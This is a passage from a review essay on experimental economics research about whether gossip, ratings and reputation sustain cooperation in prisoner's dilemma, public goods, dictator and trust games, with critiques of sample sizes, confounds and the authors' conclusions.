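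Cooperation rose by 16 points in the group with random partners and by 13 points in the group that chose from a list. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if players had been choosing carelessly, many cooperators would have switched to defection. Only 3 did, while 36 players switched from defection to cooperation. Two of the same researchers later worked with others on a laboratory experiment with actual gossip. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) also report that cooperation increased when players could be selected.

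About a third of the players who defected in the first game cooperated in the second. Most of those who cooperated in the second game had also cooperated in the first, when they had nothing to gain from it. Selection therefore explains only part of the cooperation in Study 3. The condition c < pD + m helps to show which players might have responded to selection.

### Did it pay to be chosen?

Cooperating in the second game costs 10 cents, and the financial return is a chance to play another game with Person C. Nobody will rate the player's choice in that last game, so a player who cares only about money will defect. If half of the people in Person C's position cooperate, a player who defects keeps 10 cents and has an even chance of receiving 20 more, so the game is worth 20 cents on average.

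Let s be the amount by which cooperating raises the chance of selection. The experimenters promise to deliver the stars, so p is 1, and D is 20s. With image value m, also in cents, a player cooperates if

10 < 20s + m

s has to be greater than 0.5 if the player places no value on a good reputation for its own sake (m = 0), but only greater than 0.3 if the player values it at 4 cents.

The return is smaller for a player who intends to cooperate in the last game as well. That player gives up the 10 cents again and can expect only 10 cents from the partner. Even if the player were certain to be selected, the return would only repay what they gave up by cooperating earlier. The chance of being selected is therefore worth most to people who plan to look cooperative now and defect later, which works against Person C, who is trying to find a good partner.

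The group that picked partners from a list gives an idea of how large s could be. About 75 per cent picked the person with five stars. If the other 25 per cent spread their choices evenly, each of the four remaining people had about a 6 per cent chance of being picked. Moving from a low grade to five stars would then raise the chance of selection by 0.69, which is worth 13.8 cents. Cooperating cost 10 cents, so a player would gain nearly 4 cents by doing it.

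Not every cooperator received five stars, but the average of 4.91 in Study 1 means that at least 91 per cent did. Some raters were lenient, so defectors did not always receive low grades. Even so, cooperating was still the better choice if fewer than about 18 per cent of defectors received five stars. That is likely but not certain, because the paper shows the distribution of grades only in a chart.

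A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes only one five-star player on the list. Capraro and colleagues describe a list of five people with different grades, but the instructions for the second stage mention only that each person on it would have a score. Raters give nearly every cooperator five stars, so a player could reasonably have expected several rivals with the same rating. If all five people on the list have five stars, each has a 20 per cent chance of selection, so a place worth 20 cents has an expected value of only 4 cents. For a player who would have no chance of selection after defecting, cooperating therefore brings an expected gain of 4 cents and costs 10 cents.

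Players who chose from a list had just seen one person at each grade, so they had some reason to expect a similar list in the second stage, where five stars would make them stand out. Players with a random first partner had less reason to expect this. Among defectors, 30 per cent of those who had seen the list switched, compared with 41 per cent of those who had not. If players were working out the odds, we would expect the first figure to be higher. The difference is well within chance, but it does not support the idea that players calculated carefully.

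It seems more likely that participants followed a rough rule, such as "people choose partners with good ratings, so get a good rating". They may also have overestimated their chance of selection, or disliked the idea of Person C reading a poor grade and passing them over. In the last case, the motive is partly image value. The amount at stake was so small that an image value of a few cents could have determined whether many players cooperated, so the rise in cooperation cannot be attributed to the money alone.

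### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The conclusion that reputation does nothing without consequences depends on the null result in Study 1. The best estimate there is that ratings raised cooperation by 2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 12 points to a rise of about 16. The data are compatible with ratings having no effect, slightly discouraging cooperation, or persuading roughly a third of would-be defectors to cooperate.

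If ratings raise cooperation by 10 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 28 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, Capraro and colleagues would have needed about 390 players in each group, four times as many as they had. They could reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more, such as the drop in cooperation with one-star partners.

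A rise of about 10 percentage points would not be unusual in research of this kind. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from 117 papers that compared more and less observable decisions. They counted a decision as having no consequences if participants did not expect it to affect how others treated them within the experiment. The average correlation between being observed and behaving generously was 0.119 for these decisions and 0.248 for decisions with consequences. If the two groups are equal in size and about half of the players cooperate, a correlation of 0.119 corresponds to a difference of about 12 percentage points, which is well inside the interval from Study 1.

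That average may be too high a benchmark for anonymous players on a website. Bradley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.170 in laboratory studies but only 0.077 elsewhere, which is about 8 points on the same conversion. They also mention that participants might wonder what would happen if they met an observer outside the laboratory. If so, participants saw possible consequences in some decisions that the researchers classed as having none. This worry hardly arises on Mechanical Turk, where the partner is an unknown person somewhere in the country. If the expected effect is 8 points, Capraro and colleagues had less than one chance in five of detecting it.

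The meta-analysis partly supports their general view, since observation had about twice the effect when it carried consequences. The support is weaker than the two averages suggest, because experiments with consequences may also differ from those without in other ways. When Bradley and colleagues considered the significant factors together, only whether participants decided once or repeatedly still made a clear difference. The average effect without consequences was also clearly above zero, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that consequences are necessary.

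Nor can one establish the importance of consequences by noting that cooperation rose significantly in Study 3 and not in Study 1. The same objection applied to Piazza and Bering's identified and anonymous givers, and Andrew Gelman explains it in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. The comparison that matters is between the two effects. Cooperation rose by 14.6 points in Study 3, with a standard error of 2.6, and by 2.3 points in Study 1, with a standard error of 7.2. The difference is 12.3 points and its standard error is

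√(2.6² + 7.2²) = 7.7

which gives a Z of 1.6 and a p of about 0.11. Selection may well have had a larger effect than a rating alone, and that is the better bet on these numbers. But a difference of this size would arise fairly often by chance even if the two effects were equal.

### What else differed between the studies?

The two increases in the calculation above may not be comparable. In Study 1, Capraro and colleagues compared different people who made the same decision under different instructions. In Study 3, they compared the same people before and after the instructions changed. Because no group played twice without any rating, we do not know how many defectors would have cooperated in the second game anyway. Some may have felt that they had earned enough from the first game to be generous in the next. Others may have noticed that only the rating was new and guessed that the researchers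 hoped they would respond to it.

A repeated game without ratings would probably not have produced 36 switches in one direction and 3 in the other, but it could have produced some of those switches. If a quarter of the 36 players had switched for other reasons, the increase due to the rating and selection would fall from about 15 points to 11.

Study 3 also changed the audience when it added the consequence. Only the partner judged the player in Study 1, whereas in Study 3 a rater who had not played with the participant judged the choice and passed that judgement to a third person. This is much closer to gossip, and it could raise m as well as D. To isolate the consequence, Capraro and colleagues would have needed a group in which Person B awarded the stars and Person C saw them but could not choose a partner. The same people would then have seen the same ratings in both conditions, and only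 Person C's ability to choose a partner would have differed.

Before deciding, participants in Study 3 also had to answer comprehension questions about who would rate them and what Person C would do with the rating. The rated players in Study 1 answered questions only about the payoffs. Few of them can have missed the rating, since they saw a notice about it in capital letters and a reminder on the screen where they made their choice. But participants in Study 3 had just answered a question about how a stranger would use their rating, so they were likely to have it in mind.

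The rated and unrated players may not have been randomly assigned to their groups within a single experiment. In the main text, Capraro and colleagues describe seven conditions in Study 1, including the rated group. In the appendix, they list only six for Study 1 and print the rated players' instructions under Study 2, as one of two versions they randomly assigned to participants. If the appendix is right, the rated and unrated players took part in separate experiments, perhaps on different days and with different mixes of people. The interval of 14 points either way doesn't account for such differences. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the Study 2 condition that promised future work. They compared that condition with the unrated group only to see whether a large change was likely.

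### Small stakes, failed tests and deception

The tiny stakes make the null result more informative in one respect, because anyone who valued a good rating at just over 10 cents should have cooperated. But people may also care less about how they look when only 10 cents are involved. A partner who loses the chance of 20 cents has little to resent, and a player can easily dismiss a poor grade for such a minor offence. If the value of a good rating (m) shrinks along with the cost of cooperating (c), we can learn little from the experiment about a choice over 10 dollars, because it is hard to guess which would grow faster as the stakes rise.

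Capraro and colleagues excluded the people who failed the test of the rules, about 41 per cent of those who started. This should have made a real effect easier to detect, since people who misunderstand the payoffs add noise. It also limits the results to people who had just confirmed that keeping the money would earn them more. That reminder might have made them think more about money and less about their image. But the rated and unrated players answered the same four questions, so the exclusions are unlikely to have hidden a difference between them.

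Deception matters more in Study 3, where there was no further game and Person C never chose anybody. Capraro and colleagues argue that some participants probably suspected this, so the true effect of selection is larger than the one they measured. Their argument about disbelief is reasonable, but the second set of instructions may also have prompted people to do what the researchers seemed to want. That would bias the measured increase upward, so it is not necessarily a lower bound.

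The rated players in Study 1 were told the truth, but some may not have believed it. A player who doubted that a real partner would rate the choice had no image to protect. The same player would also have had less reason to cooperate in the unrated game, since there might be no partner to benefit. Capraro and colleagues did not report asking participants whether they believed the instructions, so it is unclear how common these doubts were.

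### How much of the conclusion stands?

Capraro and colleagues write that the threat of gossip "is effective only when consequences of reputation are evident". The word "evident" lets the claim cover Study 2, where a good rating might have led to more work but cooperation still did not clearly rise. They ran that study to find out why ratings had failed in Study 1, not to test a prediction that consequences must be obvious. Their reading is at least sensible, since a player who cannot tell what a rating is worth has little reason to cooperate to earn it.

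The positive half of the claim is fairly well supported. When participants believed that somebody would use their stars to choose a partner, about a third of those who had defected earlier now cooperated, and hardly any of those who had cooperated defected. It is unclear how much of this change came from the prospect of another game and how much from the wider audience.

The word "only" goes beyond the evidence. Study 1 makes it unlikely that a private grade from an anonymous partner raises cooperation by 20 points or more in a game for 10 cents, but an effect of 5 or 10 points is still possible. The study also did not test what happens when the partner tells someone else. It therefore does not contradict Piazza and Bering, whose clearest result came from people the listener could identify, or Beersma and Van Kleef, whose participants expected to meet the group. Wu and colleagues' comparison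 between a future partner and a stranger is better evidence that consequences matter.

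## Can gossip keep strangers cooperating when they cannot choose their partners?

In Capraro and colleagues' last study, participants believed that a good rating could get them another game. But people often cannot choose their partners. According to the rule of indirect reciprocity, they can keep cooperating if enough of them know each other's records. Two experiments in Budapest tested whether gossip can spread those records well enough.

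In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020), 160 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of 20. In each round, everyone played two games at once, one with each of two randomly drawn partners. If both players cooperated, each earned 1,500 forints (about 4.70 euros), and if both defected, each earned 500. If only one defected, the defector earned 2,500 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperating so cost a player 1,000 forints when the partner cooperated and 500 when the partner defected. At the end, the experimenters paid each person their average earnings from six randomly drawn rounds.

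For the first five rounds, players knew each other only by identity number and had no way to communicate. From round 6, each round had five steps:

1. Players saw their own table of scores for the other 19, from 0 to 100, and played their two games. In round 6 every score stood at 50.
2. They saw the results, along with both choices in one randomly drawn game between two other people.
3. They could send up to four messages to one randomly drawn listener. Each message was a happy, neutral or sad face attached to the number of a player they wanted to comment on.
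4. They read the messages sent to them, with the gossiper's number attached, and revised their scores according to how far they trusted each person.
5. They learned the average score that the others had given them.

Apart from that average, the scores were private. If a player gave someone 90 points, nobody else could see it, and the good opinion could spread only through another message.

### Scarce or unlimited, symbolic or paid

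The experiment had four treatments, with 40 people in each. In two of them, players could give everyone 100 points. In the other two, they had 950 points to divide among 19 people, an average of 50 each, so they could praise one person only by giving less to others. Samu and colleagues also varied whether the scores directly affected earnings. In the paid treatments, a player gained 20 forints for each point their average score was above 50 and lost 20 for each point below. A player whom everyone scored at zero would lose 1,000 forints in that round, twice what a game of mutual defection paid. In the unpaid treatments, scores had no direct effect on earnings.

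Even unpaid reputation could affect a player's earnings, because anyone who had given that player a low score, or had heard the gossip, could defect when they met that player later. With two partners in every round, any two players met about 1.8 times on average during the 17 rounds with gossip. The material incentive, pD, was small but not zero, so these treatments cannot isolate image value. Capraro and colleagues tried to isolate it by using ratings that had no consequences.

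Samu and colleagues expected gossip to raise cooperation, and scarce scores to raise it further by making players compete for good opinions. They expected payment to lower it. If everyone earns money from a good reputation, observers cannot easily tell who is committed to the group and who wants the bonus. The money may also displace the motives people already had for behaving well. They therefore expected cooperation to be lowest when scores were unlimited and paid.

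| Scores | Cooperation in rounds 1–5 | Cooperation in round 6 | Change in points | Share of possible messages sent | Did others cooperate more with past cooperators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, unpaid | 24.5% | 24.3% | −0.2 | 53.5% | From round 10 |
| Unlimited, paid | 29.1% | 33.8% | +4.7 | 51.8% | Not detectably |
| Scarce, unpaid | 21.6% | 28.4% | +6.8 | 56.8% | Not detectably |
| Scarce, paid | 21.1% | 32.9% | +11.8 | 45.7% | Yes |

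Only the rise in cooperation with scarce, paid scores was statistically significant, and in every treatment cooperation later fell back to its starting level or below. The prediction about payment failed. The one significant rise came in a paid treatment, and cooperation was highest overall with unlimited, paid scores, although that group had also cooperated most before anyone mentioned scores.

### What the rise in round 6 measures

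Players made their choices in round 6 before anyone had sent a message, so the rise was a response to the threat of gossip rather than to gossip they had heard. The later rounds show whether gossip then had consequences for the players it described.

This measure is imprecise. Forty players made about 80 choices in round 6, so the percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, or more if players tend to choose the same way in both games. Cooperation rose only 5 points more with scarce, paid scores than with scarce, unpaid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the treatments began, when all four groups were playing the same game, their cooperation rates already differed by as much as 8 points. The group with the significant rise started lowest and ended slightly below the group with unlimited, paid scores. The paper's title emphasizes the combination of scarcity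 and payment, which may have done no better than payment alone.

Cooperation may also rise simply because the game stops and starts again. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, found this pattern outside the laboratory. They studied 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone whose members were jointly liable for a loan. In groups that went on to another loan, the share of each monthly payment that arrived on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. It rose by 4.24 points when the next loan began, although the members and their incentives had hardly changed. Staff had reminded members of their responsibilities before the new loan, much as an experimenter does when giving new instructions.

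The Budapest experiment had no group that paused after round 5 and then continued without gossip, which would have shown whether the restart alone changed cooperation. The closest comparison is the treatment with unlimited, unpaid scores, where players received new instructions and cooperation did not change. This is evidence against a large restart effect here, but 80 choices are too few to rule out an effect of about 5 points.

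### Where the chain weakened

The messages in Budapest were mostly accurate. Players tended to send happy faces about people who had cooperated and sad faces about people who had defected. Players who had defected were milder about other defectors, as were some of the raters who gave star ratings in Capraro and colleagues' study.

Compared with hearing nothing, listeners scored the target about 7 points higher after a happy face and about 7 points lower after a sad face. Players also cooperated more with partners they had scored higher, although this link was weaker when scores were unlimited and paid.

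Each link held, but players sent only 52 per cent of the messages they could have sent, even though sending them was free. The share was lowest in the treatment with scarce, paid scores, where praising someone else could cost the gossiper money. Players in that treatment also sent more negative messages about people with high scores than players in other treatments did, which Samu and colleagues interpret as strategic gossip against rivals.

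News of a single choice reached roughly three of the 19 possible partners. The current partner always saw it, and on average about one outsider did too. Each of them used about half of their chances to gossip, so roughly one more person heard about it. A randomly drawn partner in the next round therefore had about a 16 per cent chance of knowing what the player had done. But if a player defected in both games every round, and people kept their scores up to date, about half of the group would know about it after two rounds and about 80 per cent after five.

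So within a few rounds there was enough information to tell habitual defectors from the rest, but players made limited use of it. The treatment with scarce, paid scores was the only one in which people who cooperated more over the whole experiment also met more cooperation from others, and the correlation was moderate (0.38). With unlimited, unpaid scores, a correlation of 0.32 appeared from round 10 onwards. The other two treatments showed no reliable correlation. With 40 players, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant, so weaker ones could have gone unnoticed, but a correlation that weak gives people little reason to protect their reputation.

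In the treatment with unlimited, unpaid scores, reputations came to reflect behaviour fairly well, but cooperation did not rise. This result counts against the idea that good information is all that players need to cooperate.

### Why a good reputation paid so little

When most people defect, a good reputation does not help much, because even people who think well of you may defect. In an invented example, partners cooperate 40 per cent of the time with a player who always cooperates, and 15 per cent of the time with one who always defects. Even so, the cooperator earns an average of 600 forints a game (0.4 × 1,500), while the defector earns 800 (0.15 × 2,500 + 0.85 × 500).

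The bonus in the paid treatments could in principle have made up the difference. The score changes that Samu and colleagues estimated across all treatments can be used to calculate roughly what a single act of cooperation was worth. If the partner had cooperated, cooperating instead of defecting raised the score the partner gave the player by about 28 points and the score an outside observer gave by about 6. Sending a listener a happy face about the player instead of a sad one raised the listener's score by 14. Averaged over 19 scorers, these 48 points come to 2.5 points, or about 51 forints a round. Cooperating with a cooperator cost 1,000 forints, so the player would need about 20 rounds to get the money back, assuming that the better scores lasted and that each game's payoff counted in full. The same calculation for a partner who had defected gives 33 forints a round against a cost of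 500, or about 15 rounds.

Seventeen rounds remained when the bonus was introduced, and each passing round left less time to recover the cost. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, so they almost certainly did not calculate this. But they saw their average score after each round, and some may have noticed how little one generous choice changed it. That would help explain why the promise of payment worked at first and then wore off.

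Scarcity was meant to keep scores informative, and there is some sign that it did. When scores were unlimited and paid, players could do each other a favour without losing anything by giving high scores, and they did. The average score was 68.4, against 48.5 in the experiment as a whole, which gave players an average bonus of about 370 forints a round. Samu and colleagues estimate that when an observer in that treatment saw two well-regarded players in a game, each ended up with about 76 points whether they had cooperated or defected, so the payment could not encourage them to cooperate. When scores were scarce and paid, such a player ended up with 55 points after cooperating and 48 after defecting.

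In the doctoral dissertation *Reputation and cooperation in social dilemma games*, Samu (2023) concludes from this that good reputations should be scarce if they bring direct benefits and unrestricted if they do not. This rule matches the two treatments in which people came to treat past cooperators better, but it differs from the original predictions that scarcity would help and payment would hurt. It also rests on a pattern across four treatments with two sessions each, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

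### Cross-checking and bonding

In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) tried to make gossip more reliable. They recruited 234 students for 12 sessions and again ran five rounds without gossip, followed by rounds with happy, neutral and sad faces and private scores. They cut the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2,500 to 2,000 forints, and replaced the identity numbers with the names of moons, each beginning with a different letter.

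They also changed who met whom. From round 7, half of the players in each round faced one person who had just sent them gossip and another whom that gossip was about. The other half faced one person they had sent gossip to and another who had been in a position to hear about them. Everyone knew these rules, so players deciding whether to cooperate could expect an even chance of soon meeting someone who had just had the opportunity to hear about them. That chance was much higher than in the earlier experiment. However, the computer picked the targets at random, so gossipers often had to comment on people they had not just played. They could then rely on an old score, and the gossip that reached the next partner might not reflect the target's latest choice.

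Players could send two messages a round, and the treatments differed in how they could use the second. In the control treatment, it went to a new listener and concerned a new target. With cross-checking, a player who had heard gossip could ask another person for an opinion of the same target. With bonding, the listener could send gossip back to the gossiper. Samu and Takács reasoned that people who exchange gossip form a tie that gives them a reason to be honest. However, swapping smiling faces on a screen creates only a weak tie between strangers, and Samu and Takács acknowledge that they could test only this one feature of real bonds.

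In every treatment, players' earnings depended on how their average score compared with the average score of five fixed rivals. Each point of difference was worth 20 forints under what Samu and Takács call high competition and 2 forints under low competition.

Cooperation averaged 38.7 per cent in the first five rounds, rose to 52.1 per cent in round 6, and then eroded to 29.6 per cent by the last round. The averages by treatment were:

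| Treatment | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Control | 41.8% |
| Bonding | 40.3% |
| Cross-checking | 30.9% |
| High competition | 43.7% |
| Low competition | 31.7% |

(Half of the sessions in each of the first three rows had high competition and half had low, so the last two rows divide up the same players in another way.)

The jump in round 6 again came before anyone had gossiped, and this experiment had no treatment that could show the effect of a restart alone, because every group received gossip and a paid score at the same time. The jump is also harder to interpret because 44 of the 234 players ran out of time in that round. They earned nothing, and the computer paid their partners as if the slow players had defected. If the percentages count slow players as defectors, more than 52 per cent of those who decided in time cooperated.

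Neither remedy maintained cooperation. Bonding made listeners put more weight on good news, but it made no real difference to how people played. Cross-checking stopped players from disparaging their rivals, as intended, but only when little money was at stake. Players who cross-checked often heard conflicting opinions about the same target, and they gave lower scores on average (37.5, against 47.9 in the control treatment).

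Cross-checking also limited how many people players could hear about. Two messages could cover two people in the control treatment, but with cross-checking both were about the same person. Players with cross-checking used only 74 per cent of their chances to gossip, compared with 95 per cent in the control treatment, so they may have known less about the group as a whole. Adding cross-checking to the usual messages would be a fairer test of whether it helps.

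### Competition, or just more money?

Cooperation was 12 points higher under high competition than under low. Samu and Takács conclude that intense competition for reputation helps gossip to promote cooperation. But players competed with five rivals in both conditions, and only the payment per point changed, from 2 forints to 20. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether they responded to rivalry or to being paid more for a good reputation. Separating the two would require a treatment that paid 20 forints a point for beating a fixed standard, such as the 50 points in the earlier experiment.

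Cooperating cost 500 forints, whatever the partner did. By their estimates, cooperating instead of defecting raised the score a player got from the partner by about 18 points, and a happy face instead of a sad one raised the score from a listener by about 13. Averaged over 19 scorers, that comes to 1.6 points. In the high-competition condition, at 20 forints a point, the bonus would repay the cost after about 16 rounds if the scores lasted. In the low-competition condition, at 2 forints a point, it would take nearly 160. For anyone who cared only about money, the bonus was therefore nearly worth cooperating for under high competition but too small to matter under low competition.

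Players in the high-competition condition cooperated more even with partners they thought badly of, and their partner's score affected their choice less than it did under low competition. We would expect this from people trying to earn good scores from everybody. Someone who is paid for popularity has a reason to help even known defectors, whom a discriminator would refuse, because the score a defector gives counts as much as anyone else's. Paying for reputation thus seems to have raised cooperation partly by bypassing indirect reciprocity.

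Cooperation still declined under high competition, but more slowly, and the size of the effect is uncertain. The statistical models account for each person making many choices, but people in the same session also influence one another, and a group that starts out uncooperative may stay that way. With six sessions in each condition, the difference is less certain than the p-value below 0.001 suggests.

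Across all conditions, players cooperated more with people who had cooperated before. Gossip reflected how players had behaved, and listeners believed it and acted on it, but cooperation still declined. Samu and Takács accept that a reliable reputation system is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation, even in a milder dilemma.

### Was the experiment too hard on cooperation?

Samu and colleagues had suggested several reasons why gossip failed in the first experiment. The temptation to defect may have been too strong for even a working reputation system to overcome. Cooperation may have collapsed before reputations had time to form. Players may also have mixed up people they knew only by number. The later experiment offers some evidence on these explanations because it changed the payoffs and the names, but it also changed other things.

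The severity of the game can be measured fairly exactly by the share of partners who must know a defector's record before defection earns less than discriminating. If everyone else is a discriminator and a share q of partners knows the record, a defector in the 2020 game earns 2,500(1 − q) + 500q on average, while a discriminator earns 1,500. The defector therefore earns less when q exceeds one half. With the milder 2021 payoffs, the defector earns 2,000(1 − q) + 500q, and the threshold falls to one third.

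People also cooperated more in the milder game from the beginning, at 38.7 per cent against an average of about 24 per cent in the harsher game, before gossip was introduced in either. The payoffs may not fully explain this difference. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied payoffs systematically in experiments with 1,993 people. They found most consistently that cooperation rises with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. This gain was 1,000 forints in both Budapest games, which differed only in the temptation to defect against a cooperator. More temptation reduced cooperation when the same people played several games with different payoffs, but the researchers detected no such effect when each person played a single game. Each Budapest player saw only one set of payoffs but played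 many rounds. The harsher payoffs probably explain part of the low cooperation in 2020, but payoffs do not explain the decline in 2021, when they were milder and did not change between rounds.

The suggestion about timing is more plausible. By the time gossip was introduced in 2020, three quarters of choices were already defections, so there were few good reputations to spread and few cooperators to reward them. Even if gossip had started earlier, it would have had to counter a strong tendency for cooperation to fall. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) describes a public goods game among changing strangers in which a control group paused after ten rounds and then continued as before. Average earnings fell from 70 New Zealand cents in round 11 to 55 in round 20. Since everyone earned 50 cents if nobody contributed and a dollar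 if everybody contributed everything, contributions must have dropped from about 40 per cent to 10 per cent of the maximum. Compared with that, a fall from 52 to 30 per cent might even mean that gossip slowed the decline, but the comparison is weak because the games and countries were different.

Timing does not seem to fully explain the results. About half of the 2021 players' choices were cooperative when gossip began, so they had plenty of cooperators to talk about, yet they did not sustain that cooperation. A proper test of whether timing matters would introduce gossip in the first round and include a second group that plays the same rounds without gossip.

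Memory is the least convincing of the three explanations. Players had an on-screen table of the scores they had given each person, so they did not need to recall who number 14 was, provided they had updated the score at the time. The moon names, which are easier to remember, did not stop cooperation from eroding either. Using real identities would be a bigger change, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2017) found that people cooperated more under their real names, whereas *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, an experiment with 144 villagers in Namibia, found the opposite in a public goods game. Neither result is much evidence about memory, because people who know each other's identities can also carry grudges and favours out of the experiment.

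Keeping the scores private may have mattered more than any of these. A player's good opinion could help the target only when the two met again, or when one message out of four happened to reach the right listener. In *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation*, Nesterov instead let reports accumulate in lasting records. These ratings raised cooperation above the baseline, and written reviews raised it further, even though players had to pay to leave them. Public records raise p because a new partner can look up what a whole group has learned.

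Being unable to choose partners also reduces cooperation, at least in simulations. In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, agents who exchanged gossip cooperated in 15 to 25 per cent of interactions when the program paired them at random, and in 85 to 90 per cent when they could choose their partners. When agents could choose, one with a bad reputation lost the whole interaction. In Budapest, a player with a bad reputation still had two partners in every round, and could still earn 2,500 forints from any partner who had not heard about it.

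## Do approval, disapproval or being watched work without material consequences?

In the Budapest experiment, cooperation declined even though a good reputation could bring money. In other experiments, players rated one another's behaviour and cooperated more, although the ratings did not affect anyone's earnings. Image value is the obvious explanation for this increase, provided that the ratings could not lead to anything else.

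### Why do people split money exactly in half?

In the dictator game, 20 to 30 per cent of dictators typically give away exactly half. Hardly anyone gives more, and often few give slightly less. In *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) developed a model to explain this pattern, which assumes that people care how others see them.

In the model, a dictator who gives away a share x of the money has a total satisfaction of

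U = F(1 − x, s) + tG(x − ½)

F is the dictator's satisfaction from the money kept, 1 − x, and from social image, s. G is highest when the split is equal and falls as the split becomes less equal in either direction. The weight t is how much the dictator cares about fairness. Only the dictator knows t, and s is the audience's estimate of it, so dictators in this model want others to believe they care about fairness. The image value m in the condition c < pD + m corresponds to the increase in F when s rises.

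A love of fairness cannot produce equal splits by itself. If image does not matter and a dictator's satisfaction is 1 − x − t(x − ½)², where x is the share given away and t is the weight placed on fairness, then for t above 1 the best gift is x = ½ − 1/(2t). Out of 20 dollars, a dictator with t = 5 gives 8 dollars, one with t = 10 gives 9, and one with t = 50 gives 9.80. Nobody gives exactly 10, because close to an equal split, keeping a few more cents is hardly unfair and the dictator still values the money.

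An audience gives dictators a reason to look fair. Raising a small gift is easier for people who care about fairness, so a larger gift is a credible sign that the giver is fair. This stops working above half, because giving 12 dollars out of 20 makes the split less fair again, which bothers fair-minded people the most. Dictators who want to stand out as fair therefore "run out of space", as Andreoni and Bernheim put it, and end up giving half. Giving 9.50 instead makes little sense, because it saves only 50 cents and looks less fair than giving 10. The more people care about their image, the more of them should give exactly half.

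Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by giving some dictators a way to hide a selfish choice. Fifty-nine pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each divided 20 dollars, knowing that everyone in the room would see who had received what from whom. In one condition, the computer sometimes overruled the dictator and gave the recipient either 1 dollar or 19. The audience knew how often this happened but not in which cases. When the computer never intervened, 69 per cent of the dictators gave half and 3 per cent gave 1 dollar. When it intervened three times out of four, only 34 per cent of those who were free to choose gave half, and 48 per cent gave 1 dollar.

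The money at stake was the same in both cases, so about a third of the dictators seem to have given up 9 dollars only when the audience would know the choice was theirs. That is strong evidence that people pay to influence what others think of them. It does not isolate image value, because the audience were fellow students who could see the dictator's face and might meet the dictator again. Andreoni and Bernheim saw no need to separate the two motives. In their model, a dictator may want s to be high either because it is pleasant to be thought fair or because others treat people better when they consider them fair.

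### Disapproval that costs nobody anything

An experimenter can rule out meetings after the game by keeping players anonymous and letting them judge each other on a screen. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) did this in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* with students at Purdue University in the United States and in Lyon. Groups of four played a public goods game in which each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member.

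After ten rounds, the players could see what each of the others had contributed and assign them between zero and ten points of disapproval. In some groups, the points had no effect on anyone's earnings. In others, each point was a fine that cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent, and the player who imposed it also had to pay. Ten rounds later, the experimenters removed the option to assign points.

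With free disapproval, average contributions rose from 6.55 tokens to 8.97, nearly half the increase seen with fines, where they rose from 6.03 to 11.14. The two systems did not detectably differ in the first five rounds, but by the tenth round groups with fines were contributing more. Nobody lost money through free disapproval, so average earnings rose at once. Groups with fines initially spent and lost more on punishment than they gained from higher contributions.

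Contributions fell in all 23 groups once players could no longer assign points. The earlier rise was therefore unlikely to be only a restart effect, because the return to the old rules was also a restart.

But the groups stayed together, so disapproval could carry a material threat. A player who assigns ten points may be warning that they will contribute less next time, which would reduce a free rider's earnings. The experimenters listed contributions in a new random order each round so that players couldn't follow one person's record, but a warning could still influence whoever received it.

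Masclet and colleagues also ran three sessions in which players joined a new group every round once free disapproval became possible. These players contributed 4.97 tokens on average, 4 fewer than players in fixed groups who had the same option. Masclet and colleagues concluded that disapproval works at least partly because people meet again. That is probably right, but the strangers had played their first ten rounds in fixed groups, so they started changing partners at the same moment they gained the option to disapprove. A fair comparison would need players who started changing partners without gaining that option. Disapproval may have kept the strangers' contributions from falling faster.

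### When only the target sees the rating

A private rating should matter only to a person who cares what the rater thinks. *Peer Approval Concerns Promote Cooperation in Public Goods Experiments*, by Faillo, Grieco and Zarri, compared private ratings with ratings that the whole group could see. At the University of Trento, 224 students played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the previous experiment. Players got new labels every round, so nobody could build an individual record. After each round, players rated each other's contributions from 0 ("not positive at all") to 10 ("totally positive").

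Groups without ratings contributed an average of 5.63 tokens out of 20, compared with 10.03 for groups with private ratings and 10.96 for those with public ratings. The effect of public ratings was clear (p = 0.006), but the effect of private ratings just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). The difference between private and public ratings could easily be due to chance. Because each treatment had only 14 groups and contributions varied widely between groups, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of private ratings runs from close to zero to more than 8 tokens.

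Part of that effect may be due to which players happened to be in which groups. Faillo and colleagues estimated the effect of private ratings at 3.15 tokens after adjusting for each group's average contribution in the first round and for players' backgrounds. This adjustment may remove part of the ratings' effect, because players already knew in the first round that the others would rate them.

In another treatment, players had to pay one token for each person they rated. Most soon stopped rating anybody, and contributions averaged 5.28 tokens, about the same as without ratings. The possibility of being rated was therefore not enough to raise contributions, and players apparently needed to expect that somebody would rate them.

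These groups also stayed together, so a low rating could serve as a warning here too. Lumeau, Masclet and Pénard (2013), in *Reputation and Social (Dis)approval in Feedback Mechanisms*, reduced this problem by changing partners every round. At the University of Rennes, 182 students played 20 rounds of a trust game. After each round, each player could pay one unit to give their partner a positive or negative point. In one treatment, later partners could see these points on a profile, while in another, only the person rated saw them.

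| Who could see the ratings | Amount sent, out of 10 | Average share returned | Units returned per unit sent |
|---|---|---|---|
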